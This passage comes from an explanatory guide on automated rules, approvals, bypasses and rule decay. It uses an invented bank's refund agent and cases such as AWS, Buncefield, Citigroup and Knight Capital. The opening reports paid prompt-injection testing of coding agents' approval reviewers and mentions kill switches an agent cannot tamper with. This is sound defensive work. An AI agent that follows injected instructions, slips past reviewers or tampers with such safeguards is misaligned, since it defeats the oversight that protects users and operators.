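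Codex has a similar option. Approval prompts go to the user by default, but a setting sends them to a separate reviewing agent instead (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack both products with 720 prompt injection attempts per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

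This test measured the underlying models more than the reviewers. Without a reviewer, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Against OpenAI's model, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded without its reviewer, and the rate was more than two thirds lower with it. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

A model reviewer is separate from the agent, but it applies a standard rather than a rule, so its decisions are less consistent. The bank can keep the reviewer from making the most important decisions by applying "never" rules first, as Claude Code does.

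### Deciding which questions to keep

Official guidance assumes that people should still decide some questions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four triggers for human approval, including irreversible and high-stakes actions. It also advises running safeguards such as kill switches where the agent cannot tamper with them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore tells financial firms to apply controls in proportion to their risk, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB.

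Pan adds that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls, and that some checkpoints are worth keeping for accountability even if staff rarely intervene. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. At that cost, a checkpoint that catches no problems is an expensive way to record who approved each action.

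Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", the system show them examples of the actions they would be asked to approve, and how often. The system could run reversible actions after a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If a user repeatedly approves actions for one recipient, the system could add an allow rule for that recipient alone, once the user confirms it.

The invented bank could apply this to its refund agent. Suppose the agent pays 200 refunds a day, 30 of them for payments more than 90 days old. Staff could settle most of those 30 in advance by allowing any refund under 100 dollars and refusing any for a payment more than two years old. If that left five questions a day, the bank could add one planted request each day that staff ought to refuse, and cancel it automatically if they approved it. After 20 working days, the bank would know roughly how well the checkpoint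 works. If staff had caught only 3 of the 20 planted requests, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the bank should replace the ask rule with a never rule and have customers with genuine claims apply to staff directly.

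## Checking how rules act in combination

A rule that passes every test on its own can still cause harm in combination with other rules. The invented bank's refund agent sends refunds only to the account that the bank's records show made the payment. Suppose the bank adds a second agent that corrects those records when customers report mistakes. Each arrangement is sensible, but a fraudster who persuades the second agent to change an account number can then collect a refund that the refund agent's rules allow.

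Engineers call this feature interaction, meaning behaviour that appears only when rules or functions that work separately run together.

### Telephone features

The term "feature interaction" comes from telephone services. In the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let telephone companies add optional features to the basic call, and different developers usually wrote and tested these features separately. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the field, gives an example with three people. Alice's line has call screening, which blocks her calls to certain numbers, including Carol's. Bob forwards his calls to Carol when his line is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is talking and the exchange forwards the call, she reaches a number that her line should block, but if the exchange doesn't forward it, Bob's feature fails.

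Some interactions are useful. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes a doctor who phones patients from home but shows them a work number. When a patient calls back, another feature finds her wherever she is. Testers therefore have to separate good interactions from bad ones, and people may disagree about which are good.

Harmful interactions arise in at least five ways.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
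|---|---|---|
| Opposite commands | Two rules give one device different instructions at the same time | A second call reaches a busy line that has both call waiting and call forwarding |
| One rule triggers another | The result of one rule meets the condition of the next | A corrected account number makes a fraudulent refund permissible |
| Loop | The results lead back to the first rule | An office phone forwards calls to a mobility service, which forwards them to the office |
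| Race | The outcome depends on which process acts first | Ten copies of the refund agent check the daily total before any of them has paid |
| Many units reacting alike | Similar rules act together, and their joint effect triggers more of them | Trading firms' software paused at the same time in May 2010, and buyers disappeared |

If two rules give opposite commands, someone who reads them side by side will usually notice. The other mechanisms are harder to find on paper because they also depend on timing, the physical surroundings or somebody else's system.

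### Rules that trigger one another

IFTTT ("if this then that") lets people connect devices and online accounts with simple rules called recipes. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan et al., 2017) examined 19,323 public recipes and found about half of them potentially unsafe. That figure counts recipes that are potentially unsafe on their own, such as one that publishes every photo taken with a phone.

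The researchers looked for chains, in which one recipe's action sets off another. They did not know which recipes any real person used, so they simulated users by drawing sets of 20 to 40 recipes, 500 times for each method of drawing. Simulated users with 20 recipes had 0.3 chains on average, those with 30 had 1.2 or 1.7 depending on the method, and those with 40 had 2.0. Almost every chain had two recipes, and more than half of the chains included a potentially unsafe recipe. In one example, a recipe takes any Facebook picture in which someone tags the user and saves it to her photo album, and another publishes every new photo in the album to her public account, so a Facebook friend can post pictures there by tagging her.

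Some chains form when one recipe changes the conditions in a room and that change triggers another. For example, one recipe may switch off a fan, which warms the room, and a second may open a window when it gets too hot. The two recipes name different devices, so comparing their text would not reveal the link. The researchers labelled such links by hand. Their model linked devices that might be in different rooms, so the true number of chains is probably lower than the model's count.

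A set of 30 recipes contains 435 pairs, so only about 1 pair in 300 formed a chain. Features that all act on the same thing interact much more often. *Does Link Prediction Help Detect Feature Interactions in Software Product Lines (SPLs)?* (2020) uses an email program with seven optional features, and 10 of the 21 pairs of features interact in unwanted ways. Encryption and forwarding, for example, each work as intended only when the other is absent. A bank whose rules all act on payments should expect a rate of interaction closer to the email program's than to the recipes'.

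### Two booksellers

In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of an out-of-print book on fly biology. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes following the prices and working out the rule each seller was using. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and some hours later the other set its price at 1.270589 times the new one.

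The lower price is easy to explain, since it makes that copy the cheapest by a hair. Eisen guesses that the dearer seller did not own the book and planned to buy the other copy if anyone ordered, which required a higher price. Each round multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate a price doubles about every three days. A price that starts at 100 dollars is 100 × 1.268ⁿ dollars after n rounds, and it passes 23 million dollars in the 52nd round, less than two months later. The higher price peaked at 23,698,655.93 dollars on April 18. Somebody evidently noticed the next day, because the cheaper seller's price fell to 106.23 dollars and the other seller's then fell to 134.97 dollars.

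A seller who tested either rule against a fixed price would have seen its own price adjust once and then stay the same. Prices rose because the product of the two factors is above 1. If the higher-priced seller had charged only 0.1 percent more than its rival, the product would have been about 0.9993, and both prices would have fallen slowly, halving in a little under three years.

Neither seller could have calculated this beforehand, because neither knew the other's rule. But either could have set a maximum price, which would have stopped the climb whatever the rival's rule was. A ceiling of 500 dollars on the cheaper copy would have stopped the climb from 100 dollars in the seventh round.

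### Acting on an outdated check

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a severe outage in October 2025 after two copies of one program interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how. DynamoDB is a database that many other services rely on, and they find it through DNS, the internet's directory of network addresses. One program regularly writes a new plan for the directory entries. Three identical updaters, in separate locations so that one failure cannot stop them all, put the plans into effect. Each updater follows two rules:

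- before starting, check that this plan is newer than the last one applied;
- after finishing, delete plans that are many generations older.

On the night of October 19, one updater made its check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, another updater applied a much newer plan and began its clean-up. The slow updater, relying on its outdated check, then wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address for the region. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, which removed all the network addresses from the entry for that address. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped every updater from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They restored the directory after more than two and a half hours.

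Problems continued until the following afternoon, partly because other automatic rules interacted during the recovery. The system that manages physical servers had to renew a time-limited lease on each one. It had so many to renew that leases ran out before it finished, which added more renewals to the queue. Later, health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The results flipped between failing and healthy, and automatic rules took working capacity out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removal.

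The customer support site had a smaller failure. Its designers had set it to bypass the account system if that system failed to respond properly. During the outage the account system did respond, but with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

### Power plants that disconnect together

On April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that cut their output or disconnected.

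Plants disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. This rule is sound for a single plant, but lines that carry less power tend to raise the voltage, so each disconnection made the next more likely. Power Peak Digest, summarising the panel's earlier factual report, says sudden losses of more than 2.5 gigawatts of wind and solar power pushed the voltage up, and further generators disconnected once it passed 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network. Protection systems explained some of the early losses, but others remained unexplained at that stage.

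In its final report, the panel attributed the blackout to a lack of voltage management, not to an overload from solar plants, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026). The factual report had already ruled out renewables as the leading cause, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* (2025).

Many plants could have helped to hold the voltage down. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. Most of these plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their effect on voltage changed with their output, not in response to the voltage itself. Responsibility for this is disputed, and the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination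 of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

### Which combinations to check

A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, the pairs take 825 hours, or about five months of one person's work, and the triples take 13 years. Each review is much shorter if pairs are checked whenever a rule is added. A new rule added to 100 others creates 100 new pairs, which take 17 hours to review. Each old rule left in the set adds another pair to check.

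Calder and colleagues found that many researchers preferred filtering, in which a quick test discards unlikely combinations before a slower examination of the rest. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) offers one such filter. It treats two software features as interacting only if they share something, such as a variable that one sets and the other uses, and argues that an interaction among three features also shows up as sharing between pairs of them. The bank could use the filter by listing what each rule reads and what it changes. The refund program reads account numbers and the records agent changes them, so the filter would flag that pair. It would miss the fan and the window unless somebody had listed room temperature as something both recipes affect.

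Pairs of rules that share something show where to look for problems, but testing each pair can miss a problem that arises only when three or more rules act together. Suppose three of the bank's rules each allow a customer up to 400 dollars a day, for late deliveries, price differences and goodwill, and the bank wants nobody to receive more than 1,000. Any two rules allow at most 800 dollars, so every pair passes, but all three together allow 1,200.

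Testers can also cover many pairs of rules in a single run. Ten runs, each with a different selection of rules switched on, are enough to cover all four on/off combinations for every pair among 100 rules. But the test cases must also trigger the rules, and someone has to know the right result.

### Exploring every order of events

Races need a different check because the same rules with the same inputs can succeed or fail depending on timing. A model checker is a program that checks every state a simplified description of a system can reach and reports any that break a stated requirement. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) applied this kind of analysis to an email system with 10 features and 27 interactions among them. Each relevant feature had its own specification, so that software could detect when another feature broke it.

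The AWS race is small enough to work through by hand if reduced to one address and two updaters. The slow updater checks and then writes an old plan. The fast updater checks, writes a new plan and cleans up. Those five steps can occur in ten orders.

| When the slow updater acts | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes before the fast updater writes | 3 | New plan in force |
| Checks after the fast updater has written | 3 | The check rejects the old plan |
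| Checks before the fast updater writes, then writes before the clean-up | 2 | Address empty |
| Checks before the fast updater writes, then writes after the clean-up | 2 | Old plan in force |

A test in which one updater finishes before the other starts covers only two of the ten orders, and both are harmless. If checking and writing become a single step that nothing can interrupt, only three orders remain, and none is harmful.

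The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of updaters and steps. Five updaters with four steps each can interleave in more than 300 billion ways. Model checkers reduce the work by treating equivalent situations as one, but designers still have to simplify the system they are modelling, and they may leave out something important. Checking a model in which updaters never stall would not have revealed the AWS race.

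Somebody must also state the requirement, such as "the address is never empty". *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which extends the subject to machine-learning models, observes that people can usually blame an interaction on a specification that failed to anticipate it. When a language model applies a standard such as "hold any suspicious payment", there is no exact specification to check. Designers can still check the ordinary rules around the model by assuming it might give any verdict.

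### Priorities

When two rules give opposite commands, a fixed order of precedence can settle which one applies. Some coding agents already do this by applying the strictest rule that matches. Zave describes a scheme for busy telephone lines in which each feature has a priority and the exchange applies only the highest-priority feature that fits. Developers can then add a feature without rewriting the others.

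The order in which rules run matters even when they do not openly conflict. In *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014), a do-not-disturb feature blocks a call before the call log can record it. If the log comes first, the call is both recorded and blocked.

Sometimes no fixed order is right. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol. Zave points out that if Bob is Alice's secretary and is temporarily at Carol's phone, Alice's calls should go on to Carol. But if Bob is on vacation and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls should stop at his phone, and only Bob's should go to his secretary, Carol. The exchange would need information about why each person is forwarding.

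Priorities also don't prevent loops and races in which the rules never compete for the same action, as with the two booksellers, who each controlled only their own price.

### Different settings and staged release

Units that react alike are less dangerous when their settings differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 plants each raise the voltage by 0.5 kilovolts when they disconnect, and that a disturbance lifts it to 435.2 kilovolts. If all 20 have a limit of 435, they all disconnect. If their limits are 1 kilovolt apart, starting at 435, the plant with the lowest limit disconnects and the voltage rises to 435.7. That is below the next limit, 436, so the cascade stops. If the limits were only 0.4 kilovolts apart, all 20 would still disconnect, because the gap between limits has to be larger than the rise from one disconnection. But with limits 1 kilovolt apart, the highest would be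 454 kilovolts, which that plant's equipment might not survive.

Varying the timing can help too. Zave describes a feature that calls two people as soon as both phones are free and tries again shortly afterwards if it fails. If Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other, the two calls collide, and they collide again because both are retried after the same delay. A random delay would soon separate them.

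Staged release means applying a new rule to a small share of cases before extending it to all of them. It can reveal interactions that nobody thought to test, as long as they are common. Suppose a harmful combination occurs once in a million payments. If a bank tries the new rule on 1 percent of its 10 million daily payments, there is about an even chance that the combination won't occur in the first week. After full release, it would occur about ten times a day.

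A small trial is also a poor test of units that react alike, because a single plant with a new limit can't start a cascade. Some combinations of rules arise only in an emergency. After its outage, AWS said it would add tests of how the server-management system recovers, alongside its existing large-scale tests.

### An overall limit

No check covers every combination of rules, so designers also need a limit on the total effect that holds whatever the individual rules do. The bookseller's maximum price and the refund agent's daily budget are examples. AWS announced another, called velocity control, which caps how much capacity a load balancer (the system that spreads traffic over many servers) can remove when health checks fail.

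In a hypothetical group of 100 servers, a cap limits removals to 20. If faulty checks mark 90 healthy servers as failed, the 80 left in service each carry 1.25 times their normal load. Without the cap, 10 servers would each have to carry ten times their normal load. But if the checks are right and 40 servers have failed, the cap keeps 20 of them in service, and about a quarter of connections fail. As with any other threshold, the designers have to weigh two mistakes, in this case removing healthy servers and keeping failed ones.

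Like the shutdown system in a refinery, the limit should be separate from the data and software that drive the individual rules.

Such a limit also needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks. A load balancer can keep sending traffic to a server that may be faulty, but a power plant cannot stay connected indefinitely at a voltage that damages its equipment. A cap on disconnections would therefore not have been enough in Spain. The grid needed a way to lower the voltage before the plants reached their limits. EPRI reported that the operator planned to start using renewable plants for this in the last quarter of 2025.

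## Controlling bypasses and overrides

An overall limit works only while it is switched on, and people switch off protective functions every day, often for good reasons. A technician testing a pressure sensor on a running plant has to keep the test signal from shutting the plant down. A pump that stops on low flow needs that stop bypassed at startup, because there is no flow until the pump runs.

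Usage varies between industries, but the terms below differ in how much protection remains.

| Term | What a person does | What still works | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Disables a protective function while the equipment keeps running | Nothing in that function | Testing, repair, start-up |
| Inhibit | Suppresses an alarm or automatic action but leaves the sensor measuring | The reading, if anyone looks at it | A smoke detector in a workshop where someone is welding |
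| Override | Lets one case go ahead against a rule or warning | The rule, for the next case | Releasing a house deposit that a fraud rule has held |
| Dismissal | Clicks a warning away without considering it | The warning, for the next case | A repeat of a warning already dealt with |

A log usually can't tell an override from a dismissal, because both consist of one click.

### What a bypass does to protection

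Suppose a shutdown function has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, meaning a fault that stays hidden until somebody tests the function or needs it. If staff test it once a year (every 8,760 hours), the chance that it has already failed climbs from zero just after a test to about 0.88 percent just before the next. On average, it fails on

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.44 percent

of the occasions when it has to act, which engineers call demands.

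Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails on 1 to 10 percent of demands, a SIL 2 function on 0.1 to 1 percent and a SIL 3 function on 0.01 to 0.1 percent. The example therefore reaches SIL 2. If staff leave it bypassed for 88 hours a year, or 1 percent of the time, it fails on about 1.44 percent of demands and drops to SIL 1. About 49 hours of bypass a year is enough to cause that drop.

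| Hours bypassed per year | Function above | Function ten times as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44% (SIL 2) | 0.04% (SIL 3) |
| 10 | 0.55% (SIL 2) | 0.16% (SIL 2) |
| 88 | 1.44% (SIL 1) | 1.05% (SIL 1) |

The better equipment fails 90% less often if it is never bypassed, but only about 25% less often with 88 hours of bypass. A plant that buys expensive equipment and bypasses it freely has therefore wasted most of the money.

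These figures assume that demands arise no more often during a bypass than at other times. This assumption fails during start-up, because temperatures and pressures are changing and staff have often bypassed several functions. If one demand in five came while a function was bypassed, the function would fail on about 20 percent of all demands, too often even for SIL 1.

Testing can also raise the failure rate, because the function is bypassed during each test. If each test takes four hours, the failure rate is 0.48 percent with one test a year, 0.28 percent with three and 0.58 percent with monthly tests. Beyond some point, the extra time in bypass raises the failure rate more than finding faults sooner lowers it.

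Staff may also forget to restore the function. If one test in 100 leaves it disabled until the next test, that adds about 1 percentage point to the share of time it is disabled, as much as the 88 hours. Testing more often doesn't reduce this, because the lapses would be shorter but more frequent.

### Running with a function switched off

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, allows a plant to keep running with a safety function bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. In practice, a properly run bypass has five parts.

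1. Authorisation. Someone who is not responsible for the day's output approves it in writing.
2. Substitute measures. Something else has to cover the danger. In the invented pressure vessel, an operator watching a gauge would be too slow unless staff also limited the inflow so that the pressure could rise only a twelfth as fast.
3. A time limit. The approval lapses after, say, eight hours, and only a more senior person can renew it.
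4. A log. It records who bypassed what, when and why, and the control room can see every bypass in force.
5. Proof of restoration. Staff test the function after reconnecting it, and a second person checks that every valve and switch is back in its working position.

The person who authorises a bypass also needs to see which other functions are off. Suppose a vessel has two independent shutdown systems, each bypassed for 1 percent of the year. If the timing of the bypasses is unrelated, both systems are off at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If the maintenance crew bypasses both in one visit for convenience, the vessel has neither for 88 hours.

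### A lever in the wrong position

On the night of December 10, 2005, petrol was flowing into a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Soon after 3 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck, so the three alarms that depended on it did not sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it also failed. The tank began to overflow at about 5:37, and just after 6:00 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

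*Buncefield*, by Britain's COMAH Competent Authority, traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock. Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever, which set off the alarm circuit, and the lever was meant to be horizontal in normal running. Lowering it was useful only where the switch guarded against a low level, and on this tank it disabled the switch. The manufacturer intended a padlock to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without it, the lever could be left in the disabling position after a test or fall into it.

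Nobody had decided to bypass the switch, so neither an authorisation form nor a log would have recorded that it was off. Checking the lever after each test could have revealed this, if the checker knew the correct position. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is more dependable than a check.

The depot had also knowingly run without this protection. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on the same tank was not working, but the tank stayed in use until a new one arrived on July 1. A busy neighbouring tank ran without a switch for at least nine months. The gauge on the tank that overflowed had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and the operations manager did not know how often because staff did not use the fault log consistently. Each device was meant to back up the other, but management never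 looked at the two sets of faults together.

### Five years in bypass

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) cites a technician's testimony that the crew routinely set some of the rig's detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms would not wake people at night. The control panel would still report gas, but no alarm would sound. The technician, Williams, said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010).

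Inhibiting the alarms may have made little difference, because even with every detector in normal mode, somebody in a control room had to sound the general alarm by hand. Several gas alarms reached the bridge, but the crew did not follow their procedure for sounding the general alarm, and nobody shut down the engines, which could have ignited the gas. The officer on watch had no training or procedure for shutting them down, and doing so would also have cut the power that held the rig over the well.

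A second function had been off for much longer. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the set of valves that can seal a well, stood in an enclosure kept at higher air pressure to keep gas out. If the pressure fell, the system cut the panel's power, and staff had to clear and restart it. This happened when someone left the panel's doors open, so the crew bypassed the function. A crew member told the chief electrician that it had been bypassed for five years and that every rig in the owner's fleet did the same.

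The crew's complaint was reasonable, since losing power to that panel is itself a hazard. But the permanent bypass removed the protection against gas, when a short delay before the power cut might have solved the problem with the doors. Investigators could not establish what ignited the gas, so we don't know whether the bypass contributed to the disaster. The maritime news site gCaptain complained in its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011) that many of the findings rested on what "might have happened".

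### Warnings that people click away

People who ignore warnings have usually learned to, because most of the warnings turned out not to matter. Users of coding agents learn to ignore approval prompts in the same way. *Critical Alarms* (Konrad, 2010) quotes a New York Times report on a 2009 Washington subway crash that killed nine people. Federal investigators had found that the crash happened partly because train dispatchers were ignoring 9,000 alarms a week, about one every 67 seconds.

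Doctors see similar numbers of warnings when they prescribe drugs by computer. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Such rates do not show how many overrides were mistakes. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing in the United States, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about 78 percent of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function and about 77 percent of alerts about allergies. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12 percent of the kidney ones, so the allergy alerts mostly wasted doctors' time while the kidney alerts were mostly right.

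A rule can even be designed so that a high override rate is correct. At the invented bank's calculated threshold, the fraud screen stops about 25,200 honest payments and 578 fraudulent ones on a normal day. Perfect reviewers would release 98 percent of them, and reviewers who released everything without looking would reach 100 percent, so the override rate barely distinguishes the best from the worst. Planted test cases, like those for the refund agent's approvals, would tell them apart.

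### Soft warnings and hard limits at Citigroup

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks. Two British regulators later fined the firm a total of about £62 million, and their notices describe each safeguard applied to the order.

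The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader can override, from hard blocks, which a trader cannot. The order set off 711 warnings, 65 of them hard, and the software listed them all in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, which the software allowed.

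| Safeguard | Value stopped | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on single share orders | $248 billion (58 orders) | $196 billion |
| 646 soft warnings | None, overridden | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation showing the total | None, accepted | $196 billion |
| Rejection for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion (7 orders) | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspension during trading | $163 billion (242 orders) | About $25 billion |

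The figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the FCA, the regulator responsible for market conduct. The software sold in small slices, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after the warnings appeared. An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The display gave little help to the trader who clicked through the warnings. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and showed a value of −58,000,000, which had the digits the trader expected. One soft warning, set at 100 million dollars, applied to the whole order and should have been the most useful of the 711. Because of the same missing feed, it showed only that the total could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list. The law firm Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines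 and UI design* suggests that the design may have trained traders to override warnings without reading them.

The trader's mistake at the final confirmation is harder to excuse, because the prompt prominently displayed the true remaining total of about 196 billion dollars. The trader clicked "OK" anyway, believing that the check was already done.

The hard limits worked where they existed, but the limit on a single share order was too high at 2 billion dollars, when the average order in the intended sale would have been about 166,000 dollars. London also had no hard limit on the total, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Afterwards, the firm cut the limit for single orders to 250 million dollars and capped the total at 4 billion. The cap on the total matters more, since without it 291 orders just under the new single-order limit could still add up to almost 73 billion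 dollars.

A cap of 4 billion would have stopped this mistake, but not a sale 50 times too large, which would come to 2.9 billion. Only a soft warning can help with sales between the normal range and the hard limit, because some sales of that size are genuine. A one-line warning comparing the total with the desk's usual orders would have a better chance of catching such an error than 711 lines about individual shares.

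People could also have caught the error during the sale. In the first few seconds, 284 alerts about oversized orders reached a monitoring desk, but the team that normally watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate them. A second team's software filtered out almost all the alerts it should have shown, and that team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

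### What a rising bypass rate reveals

Once a log exists, counting bypasses and the hours they last takes almost no effort. A rise in either is often an earlier sign of trouble than an accident, and the remedy depends on the cause.

A badly chosen setpoint leads staff on every shift to bypass the function, usually soon after a needless shutdown. On the invented vessel, an extra safety margin lowered the trip setpoint to 8.9 bar and caused 24 needless trips a year. If staff bypass the function for eight hours after each one, the function is off for 192 hours a year and fails on about 2.6 percent of demands. A setpoint of 9.05 bar has a smaller margin but still allows for steady drift, and it protects the vessel better because staff bypass the function less often. It causes 4.5 needless trips and 36 bypassed hours a year, and the function fails on about 0.85 percent of demands.

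Bypasses caused by production pressure show a different pattern in the log. They cluster before deadlines or on particular shifts, and staff keep renewing them instead of finishing the repair. At Buncefield, the amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and supervisors short of storage space sometimes let tanks fill beyond the "high-high" alarm. Changing the alarm levels would not have created more space. The US Chemical Safety Board found a similar cause in its 2011 report on an explosion that killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia. Operators had deliberately overridden an interlock, a device that blocks a step until conditions are safe, while the company was rushing a restart to resume production.

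Sometimes nobody remembers why a function or setting exists. People then log reasons such as "always off", if they log any. They can also forget why they loosened a limit. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the price movement that suspends an order from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Markets calmed, but nobody reviewed the setting until after the mistaken sale more than two years later, when the firm put it back to 5 percent.

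A falling rate of recorded bypasses is a good sign only if the log is complete, because staff who find the paperwork a nuisance may bypass equipment without recording it. Comparing the log with the actual positions of switches and valves every few weeks would show whether they do.

If the owners find that a function is no longer needed, they should also remove it from the drawings and risk calculations, because other people will otherwise keep relying on it. The control screen at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this.

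## Keeping rules up to date

Rules can fail in two ways after people set them. In configuration drift, the settings a system runs with differ more and more from those people believe it has. In rule-base decay, the settings match the record but no longer fit their purpose, because the world, the system or the staff have changed. For example, Citigroup's suspension limit decayed when markets calmed and nobody lowered it again, and a fraud threshold decays when the base rate of fraud shifts. Comparing a system with its record can reveal drift but not decay.

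### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a mismatch between one of its servers and the others brought back into use old code that no longer worked properly. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, explains how this happened.

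Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in it, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

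In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders that was due to open on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time starting July 27, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

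Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30 on August 1, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete. Staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still had Power Peg and were still receiving orders with the flag, so they began to malfunction too.

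In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The account that collected the stray trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

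Knight had reviewed its controls the year before to comply with a new SEC rule. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data. It fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders.

### Hospital alerts that stopped

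Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but when a rule wrongly stops acting, people may not notice for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults in the software that reminds doctors about tests and treatments at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
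|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Blood lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions that no child could meet | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade changed how the program handled them | A few days | 859,182 alerts too many |
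| Aspirin or similar drugs for patients with heart disease | An outside service stopped listing any drugs of this type | 19 days | 69,592 alerts too many |

The two faults that added alerts lasted only days or weeks because doctors complained. After the upgrade, for example, a healthy two-month-old boy's record contained reminders to order mammograms. The two faults that removed alerts lasted for years, and the researchers found the first only by chance, when the thyroid alert failed during a demonstration. They then plotted the daily counts of all 201 alerts and saw the gap in the lead alert. The figures are estimates based on normal alert volumes. One patient can trigger the same alert several times, so the number of patients affected is lower than the number of alerts.

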